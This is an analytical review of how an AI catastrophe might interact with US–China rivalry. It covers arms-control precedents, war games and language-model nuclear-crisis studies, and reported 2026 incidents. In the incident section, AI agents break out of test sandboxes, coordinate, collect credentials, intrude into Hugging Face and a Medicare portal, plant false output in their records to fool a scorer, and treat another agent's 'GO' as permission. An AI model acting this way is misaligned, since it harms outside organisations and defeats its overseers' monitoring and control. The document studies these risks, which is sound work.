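In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, whose work Hatz reviews, write that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The United States would have kept its bombs while the new system was being set up, and other countries would have had to stop developing theirs before they had any. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other states from getting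 nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead will look unfair to its rivals.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a worse precedent because the state broke a treaty it had signed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned these weapons but included no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president admitted to the programme in 1992.

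An article published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, predicts that American law would make American firms comply with limits on AI, while China's ruling party would make sure that Chinese firms did not. It cites Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements as precedents. States have cheated when detection was unlikely, but inspectors also watched the United States and the Soviet Union eliminate 2,692 missiles under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. However, missiles are much easier to count than laboratories, and AI is more like biology in this respect because dangerous work in both fields can look like ordinary research.

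Matthew Rendall's *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) examines why nuclear danger never led to lasting control. Rendall gives two reasons in a forum summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*. First, when the bomb was new, leaders disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's survival. Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. Second, by the time most people accepted the danger, states had built their defences around the weapons, which made them hard to give up.

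The other reason is that each generation gets most of the benefit of nuclear weapons and leaves most of the risk to its successors. These weapons seem to make major wars less frequent but lead to a far worse war when deterrence eventually fails. At the nuclear experts' rate of 0.24 per cent a year, a leader in office for eight years faces a risk of about 2 per cent, while the risk over three centuries is about 51 per cent. Rendall adds that in surveys many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, but few named it among their country's biggest problems.

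Rabitz, a political scientist, independently describes a similar trap. States find it hardest to cooperate on a new technology while its effects are uncertain, but by the time they understand it better, it is too entrenched to restrict easily. The years after 1945, however, show that a shock can make unusual ideas respectable. Hatz cites Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who found that governments seriously discussed international control of nuclear weapons in the late 1940s, although such proposals would normally have seemed naive.

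Rendall's second argument applies to AI only if the danger lasts. If developers could solve alignment once and for all, the danger would end after a single transition, leaving no risk to pass on indefinitely. Rendall doubts it will be that simple, because alignment may take long, messy work and may not stay solved. If so, each further advance in capability could seem worth the risk to the people making it, even though the accumulated risk was high.

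### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI. Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. An agreement between governments would have to bind firms that also compete with one another at home. But companies want customers, so unlike the Manhattan Project, they reveal much about what their products can do.

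Software also spreads differently. A state that steals a bomb design still has to produce uranium or plutonium for every weapon, but one that steals a trained model can run as many copies as its chips allow. Several proposals that Hatz reviews therefore treat advanced chips as the equivalent of nuclear material. The comparison is reasonable for now, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build ASI on widely available hardware. No advance in bomb design has removed the need for uranium or plutonium.

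False beliefs about who is ahead may also last longer with AI than with missiles. Photographs ended the dispute over the missile gap because they showed the number of launchers, which was close to what officials needed to know. Counting data centres would not settle a similar dispute about AI, and Rendall and colleagues note that even developers' own tests of their models are imprecise.

The largest difference is that an uncontrolled AI could harm the state that built it before any enemy used it. Before the first atomic test, in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and calculated that it would not. They understood the physics well enough to do this, but nobody can yet make an equivalent calculation for ASI. This danger might make states more careful with AI than they were with nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union continued its biological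 weapons programme even after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak killed Soviet citizens.

A hazard of this kind also gives each state a reason to care about its rival's safety work. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues think states could similarly share solutions to AI alignment. But Jeffrey Ding, whose study of such exchanges Hatz reviews, found that sharing complex safety technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Alignment methods may be harder to share than these devices, since explaining them could reveal how a country's best models work.

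## War games and simulated crises

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI or an AI system that has escaped control. War games put people, or language models standing in for them, in that position and record what they choose. These exercises are useful for finding moves that planners have overlooked and for seeing how players weigh the risk of an AI catastrophe against the risk of war. They provide very little evidence of how likely either danger is, because designers write the crisis and decide which choices the players have.

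### People playing officials

RAND runs a series of "Day After AGI" exercises. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people act as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Over two hours, they receive two instalments of a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead and recommend a response after each. Girven, one of the researchers behind the series, counted 52 sessions on nine scenarios in about a year, totalling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of sessions.

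*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions, beginning in spring 2025, of a scenario about loss of control of AI. In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

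The players' preferred approach to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If AI agents had launched it, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the agents spread further. Players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

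This is probably the most useful result from any of the human games, because it shows how one catastrophe could cause the other. A government that mistook a runaway AI for a Chinese attack could start a war and lose the partner it most needed to contain the AI, even if the AI intended neither. Uncertainty made the mistake more tempting, because players who feared further attacks favoured more aggressive action.

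Players also looked for steps that would help no matter who was to blame. They proposed strengthening cyber defences for infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they found they did not know which machines to switch off, or whether the government could do it. Companies own most of the relevant systems, many robots come from abroad, and a shutdown command sent over a compromised network might not work. Some players therefore suggested building physical off switches into the machines. Others wanted experts who could work out a rogue AI's motives and how to communicate with it.

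*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions of a game about a race between the US and China to reach AGI. Players learn that China's leaders plan to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that a leading American company has announced passing a threshold it regards as AGI and has asked for government support. Some players favoured action against China because they feared falling behind, while those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China. Because everyone had the same briefing, the exercise shows how strongly people's existing beliefs affect their choices, but not whose choice would have turned out better.

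Players who expected a first-mover advantage also wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. A race could therefore leave less time for deliberation in government as well as for testing in laboratories. This effect is easy to miss in a formal model that treats each state as a single decision-maker.

Neither exercise can show how often such crises end in war, loss of control or agreement. Play stops when the participants make their recommendations, and nobody plays China, so no rival can retaliate or accept an offer. The script for all four Robot Insurgency sessions required AI to escape control. RAND's designers chose to emphasise that risk because of its potential size, though they acknowledged that it was unclear what form it would take. Other tabletop games have separate players for the United States, China and the leading AI companies, so rivals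 can respond to each other. In those games, too, the chance of a disaster depends partly on the designers' assumptions about the technology.

The choice of players also matters. The four Robot Insurgency sessions had 50 places for players, 17 filled by current or former government officials and 33 by analysts. Only the fourth session consisted entirely of officials. RAND looked for people whose agencies dealt with AI or might be affected by it, people who had shown an interest in it, and people its own experts recommended. Such a group may take AGI more seriously than a real cabinet would. RAND's analysts identified common themes from written notes but did not publish how many players held each view. They also adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions. Agreement among the four groups is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent tests would be.

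The format has since spread to other governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. These sessions make the pool of players less American but do not add Chinese officials, whose reactions matter most to the question of war.

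*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a cyber war game in which the United States and China compete directly by distributing tokens among ten targets. Five are traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five involve AI, such as systems that optimise logistics. A side wins a target if it has at least three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first move, the American team spread its defences across both kinds of target, while the attacking side concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. Trains and aircraft kept running.

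The opening suggests that a defender who worries about new AI weaknesses may leave old ones exposed. But this lesson depends partly on the rules, which reward an attacker who concentrates its tokens. A different rule for winning a target might have favoured the American approach.

Members of the US Congress and their staff have played through a similar crisis. According to Defense One (2026), they had to decide which networks to defend first and judge whether moving American forces would deter China or provoke it. The attacks involved stolen credentials, interference with routing systems and an AI-assisted misinformation campaign. The organisers asked reporters to leave before play began so that the lawmakers could speak candidly. This probably made the game more realistic, but outsiders can't learn from the choices of people who might one day face such a crisis.

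### Experts discussing scenarios

In a scenario workshop, experts consider several possible futures and ask what governments should do about each, without making moves as players do in a war game. The workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* took place in Ottawa on 26 March 2025, with about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Its organisers built five scenarios for 2030 by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

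| Scenario | State of AI | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | About today's level, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but short of AGI and mostly controllable | People gradually lose influence |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable ASIs | War |
| Hyperpower | One controllable ASI | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable ASIs | The end of humanity |

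The table lists war as the main danger only in scenarios where people can control their artificial superintelligences (ASIs), and loss of control only in scenarios where they can't. This separation makes each danger easier to think about, but it draws attention away from the combination that the Robot Insurgency players faced, in which governments that already distrust one another have to deal with an AI that none of them controls. The organisers chose the scenarios to highlight neglected risks, not for their likelihood, so the table doesn't show how probable each danger is.

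The recommendations conflict more than the scenarios do. To prevent sudden escalation, the workshop report suggests that AI powers consider agreed procedures for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", an idea close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It also recommends preventing anyone from developing AGI or ASI until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. The first proposal is meant for continued hostility, while the second would probably require cooperation from every government with authority over a leading AI company. A discussion among 30 people who all want to avoid catastrophe can't test whether states preparing to sabotage each other would still cooperate in this way, but a game with separate national teams could.

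### Language models as national leaders

A language model can play many more crises than a group of officials, and researchers can vary the conditions one at a time. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most models in that study escalated, and some started arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

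Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same war game between the United States and China, a rare direct comparison of models with people. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. Both studies used models that are now far out of date.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of fictional nuclear powers in conflict with each other. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline written into the scenario. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly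 chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced.

The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see. Complete surrender scored −95, a return to the starting position 0, nuclear posturing 125 or more, the use of tactical nuclear weapons 450, a threat of strategic nuclear strikes 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one, and it told only the side whose action it had replaced.

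At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of games, and 850 or higher in 76 per cent. The table shows how often each model reached these levels, out of 14 appearances.

| Model | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95 per cent is better treated as an upper limit on the share of games in which a model decided to use nuclear weapons. The scale places a strategic threat above tactical use, so a leader who only threatened a strategic strike would count towards the 95 per cent. Claude explained one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Accidents also count, and 86 per cent of games had at least one. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened when an accident escalated a less extreme choice, so the only deliberate all-out war was Gemini's.

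The scoring doesn't explain as easily why the models never gave way. Even when losing badly, none of them chose any of the eight actions below zero, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. When one side took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. If governments behaved like this, threats of sabotage would be a poor way to restrain a rival's AI project. But Payne had no human players, so the games don't show whether people under the same rules would have conceded more. The rules may have discouraged concessions, because every game had a winner, usually decided by knockout and otherwise by the final balance between the two states.

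The instructions clearly affected the models' play. GPT-5.2's typical peak was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. Against other models, it lost every open-ended game but won three-quarters of those with a deadline. Each deadline came with its own scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. In another game, Claude justified a nuclear threat by citing a statement in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again. The briefing also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Some of what looks like a model's temperament may therefore come from the scenario and instructions it was given.

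The sample is also too small to support strong conclusions about rare choices. Claude never started an all-out nuclear war in 14 appearances, but this doesn't rule out a risk that no government would accept. If its true chance of starting one were 19 per cent each time, it would still start none in 14 appearances about one time in 20.

### The same question asked many times

Jensen and colleagues, at CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models single decisions to make rather than games to play. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which real country the model advised and how the question was worded. In an escalation scenario, the model chose among doing nothing forceful, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model answered every version five times, with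 the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers in all.

Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. These results seem to contradict Payne's, especially as GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, but much of the difference could come from what each study counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being nuclear use, the share of games with at least one would be

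1 − 0.98^31 ≈ 47%

If nuclear threats counted as well, a rate of 8 per cent per choice would produce at least one in 92 per cent of games. Choices in a real crisis are not independent, because one side's escalation provokes the other's. Deadlines, accidents and the reward for winning probably account for some of the remaining gap. The lower figures are still little reassurance about a long crisis, in which leaders might have to make dozens of such choices.

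The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it was also the most likely both to avoid escalation altogether and to choose nuclear use.

Changing the country being advised affected the models' choices more than changing the wording. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for only three models, by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences between countries bias, because real states have different nuclear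 doctrines. A quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The list of options can also distort the results. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control about 70 per cent of the time, but these refusals may not show hostility to agreements, because the only choices were "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions, as many diplomats probably would. On escalation, models chose it less often, in 12 of 64 answers, and most of their alternatives resembled an option already on the list.

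### From a model's play to a state's decision

A government would be more likely to ask a model for an assessment or a list of options than to let it manage a crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model used by a military would also have its own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it might behave differently from the versions they tested. They asked their questions only in English, and Touchent found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

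A model's deception of an opponent in a game is also not good evidence that it would deceive the people it works for. In Payne's games, Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear. A human player who bluffed this way would be playing well. The games show that these models can build trust and then exploit it, an ability that would make a misaligned system harder to control, but they provide no evidence about whether such a system would use it against the people it works for.

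A model that only advises could still influence a decision by determining which options reach a leader. A staff officer might receive a recommendation to threaten nuclear use, while a colleague who asked the model the same question a minute later might not. The effect on a government's actions would depend on how much officials trust the answer and whether they check it. To measure that effect, researchers would have to present the same simulated crisis to officials with and without a model's advice. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying people and models together in this way.

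## Observed AI failures and military use of AI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the computers of a company and a government agency without being told to. Armed forces meanwhile used AI to sort intelligence and find targets in wars that human leaders had started. The break-ins are direct evidence of misalignment, although they did little damage and the developers could still switch the systems off. The military record is weaker evidence about great-power war, because none of those wars was between great powers.

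### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they reached the internet, found ways to communicate, and entered OpenAI's research network and the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where AI developers share models and data. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and credentials for several of its systems.

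Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

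The agents did all this to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which were impossible, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on a search for solutions. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the program did not check how the codes had been obtained.

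Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One stopped for that reason, then resumed when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission. Others refused to take part. Some abandoned their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Collecting access is the behaviour most relevant to loss of control, because AI safety researchers have long argued that more access would help a system pursue almost any goal. The evidence is limited, however, because the agents had been assigned to break into software.

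The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. They planted false output in about 7 per cent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, though only in small trials. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scoring program.

Ordinary human mistakes made the intrusion possible. One OpenAI team had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance, and the tests resumed. OpenAI had not applied its usual monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues did not check OpenAI's claims, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.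 They relied heavily on AI tools to read the records, and they describe those tools as often unreliable.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on the definition. It arguably meets the EU's definition, because OpenAI was not reliably directing its own agents for more than a week, but it does not meet the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, and began stopping them on 19 July, the day of the first alert. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of its training programme, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success at tasks) was still on hold in late August.

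### From security tests to routine work

Other cases soon showed that more than one company had this problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Unauthorised access is weaker evidence of misalignment when a model believes it is in a simulation than when it notes that it is probably breaking the rules.

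The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's search of about 481 million of its own records found only four incidents, but the two rates are not comparable because most of those records came from settings where the model could not reach an outside system. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, since these tests ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

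The breach of an Australian government website is more worrying in this respect because it began with routine work. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that OpenAI's research team had asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine. The agent tried different ways of getting the information and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files. By late September, investigators had found no sign that it had reached personal information.

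The diplomatic consequences were larger than the damage. OpenAI learned of the breach in August but did not notify Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a general government mailbox. The message took another five days to reach the national cyber security centre. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and asked for advice on whether to refer it to the police. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI admitted responsibility. A rival government that discovered a similar breach on its own might have reacted very differently.

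Companies have not always volunteered such information, so the known cases are a minimum. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

### Low risk because of limited ability

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or to training that makes models behave well. They called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication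 but made no redactions.

Limited ability is a good reason for confidence about a particular model and a poor one for confidence about its successors. Suppose misaligned agents make 1,000 serious attempts a year to escape control, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. These figures are invented. The risk is then about 0.1 per cent a year. If better models raise the chance of success to one in 10,000, the risk becomes

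1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

even though the models are no more inclined to misbehave than before. To bring the risk back to 0.1 per cent, developers would have to prevent 99 per cent of the attempts.

Reductions of that size may be possible. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. But OpenAI already knew what behaviour to look for, and a more capable model might misbehave in ways nobody had thought to test for.

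There are signs that the margin is shrinking. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. In a separate November assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again rated catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI speeds up AI research, judgements of low risk based on models' limited abilities will go out of date faster.

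Better oversight could compensate for AI systems' greater ability, but oversight is becoming harder. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make this possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that some of them are weakening faster than the institute had expected. This matters for OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident, because that response relies heavily on monitoring written reasoning. The agents in July recorded their doubts and plans in plain words, but later models may not.

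### What incidents cost the leader

Frequent accidents could also reduce what a country gains by leading in AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a July 2026 RAND paper, Jackson (2026) argues that the first state to reach advanced AI gains benefits over many years rather than all at once, while accidents, misuse and social disruption cause losses over the same period. The state with the most total benefit after these losses wins in the long run, so a runner-up that handles incidents better could overtake the leader.

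Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 per cent lower. The table adds invented numbers, in which advanced AI brings each state benefits of 100 a year and the runner-up gets it three years after the leader.

| Leader's yearly cost from incidents | Leader's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | Runner-up overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 63 years |
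| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | After about 4 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | At once |

Resilience therefore changes the outcome of the race only if incidents cancel out nearly all the benefits. Jackson acknowledges that incidents so far have done fairly little damage and have mostly hurt the organisations that caused them, which is closer to the first row or better. The argument also assumes that the leader cannot use its head start to stop others from catching up, so it doesn't rebut the view that the leader will gain a decisive strategic advantage. And if damage spreads across borders, a follower could suffer from the leader's accidents before it has any benefits of its own.

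Still, even moderate losses weaken the incentive to race. In the earlier example based on the model by Abraham and colleagues, incidents that cut the winner's payoff from 10 to 6 would halve the gain from accelerating and turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. Governments do not seem to reason this way yet. Jackson finds that American and Chinese AI strategies both include plans for managing risk, but neither presents risk management as a source of national advantage.

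### AI in current wars

Militaries use AI most widely in intelligence and targeting. The American Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and suggests targets for officers to approve. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought a version the same spring. The Pentagon also signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It also reported that they used Claude to assess intelligence and identify targets, among other purposes, in the campaign against Iran that began the following month.

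An Associated Press investigation in February 2025 found that the Israeli military was using commercial AI models to search through intelligence and intercepted communications. One officer described targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translation. In Ukraine, both sides have fielded drones that can steer themselves over the last stretch to the target when jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

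In all these cases, people had decided to fight before they used AI. AI has sped up targeting and added new sources of error, but it is not known to have started a war, which fits Mueller's doubts about accidental war. These cases are poor evidence about the "flash war" that Brundage fears, since that would require two well-equipped powers whose automated systems could respond to each other without waiting for people.

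The Pentagon and Anthropic are in a dispute over how much independence the military may give AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Officials answered that they planned neither use but the military should be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. When the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

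In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold another version, issued under a different law. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

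That argument exposes a conflict between the two dangers. A developer's ability to restrict or correct a model after delivery provides some protection against misalignment, but to a general it means that a company could weaken a weapon in the middle of a war. The dispute shows that limits on using a language model in a fully autonomous weapon depend partly on contract terms, which a government can reject or avoid by choosing another supplier. It is not evidence that the Pentagon has used a language model in this way.

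### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to accept limits on AI in nuclear decisions, and seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control. The United States, Britain and France committed to it jointly in 2022, and US President Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the principle in November 2024.

The 2022 commitment covers all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, while the statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. Under the narrower wording, AI could detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. If an officer in Stanislav Petrov's position had believed the false alarm of 1983 because an AI system classified it as a real attack, his judgment would still have counted as human control.

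Other states also can't check whether a government is keeping its promise, because they can't inspect the software in its command centres. The pledges are still useful, since they make it harder for any of these governments to openly defend handing a launch decision to AI. But the more likely danger is that AI misleads the people who remain in charge, as the simulated crises also suggest.

### Mistaking a runaway system for an enemy

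A runaway AI could cause a war by breaking into an important system if the victim blamed a rival state. For that to happen, investigators would have to see a skilled attack without knowing its source, the developer would have to be unaware of the AI's role or stay silent about it, and leaders would have to act before learning that the AI was responsible.

The Hugging Face case met the first condition. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew that autonomous agents had attacked it over a weekend but not which model they used or who was running them. The attack combined previously unknown software flaws, stolen credentials and thousands of small actions, and a state intelligence service might have left similar traces. During the investigation, commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack records because their safety filters could not distinguish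 an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines.

Developers have been slow to recognise their own systems' work, as the next table shows.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | August | At least a month |
| Earliest known Claude case (Anthropic) | January | August or later | At least six months |

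The Medicare date is uncertain. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July, which would shorten the delay to between two and six weeks. Either date puts the breach before 24 July, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the national cyber intelligence agency, publicly warned about the Hugging Face attack. Even the shortest of these delays would have lasted through most of the 13-day Cuban missile crisis.

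If a runaway American AI system disabled a Chinese port, promptly telling China what had happened might not help. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe the explanation, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. This is the problem of private information in Fearon's theory of war. The developer's records could support the American account, but showing them to a rival would reveal how the developer's best models work. For commercial reasons, OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, and a government would probably share even less.

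No known case has come close to war. Hugging Face named no state, and no government is publicly known to have blamed another for any of these intrusions. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, and the damage was small. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed its own role, so the authorities had an unexplained intrusion to investigate for a few days. The Australian government did not face that uncertainty, because it learned of the Medicare breach and its cause at the same time.

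The same agents would be much more dangerous if they attacked a power grid or military supplier during a confrontation over Taiwan. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise suggested that a government that blamed China by mistake could turn against a country whose help it needed. Frequent accidents might make leaders slower to assume hostile intent, but they would also give a state sabotaging a rival's AI projects a believable excuse.

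## Evidence on whether the United States and China are racing

Most arguments that connect an AI catastrophe with great-power war assume that the United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI. The evidence only partly supports this. American companies are racing one another towards AGI and beyond, and American officials say the country is racing China. Chinese companies have similar ambitions, but the Chinese government's public plans are mostly about putting AI to use, and there is little public evidence that it is trying to reach ASI first.

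Fear of a rival can be enough to weaken safety work or prompt a preventive attack, even if the United States and China are not racing. But the usual reason for accepting the risks of AI catastrophe and war is that if one country slowed down, the other would develop advanced AI first, and this holds only if the other country is a real rival.

### What would count as a race

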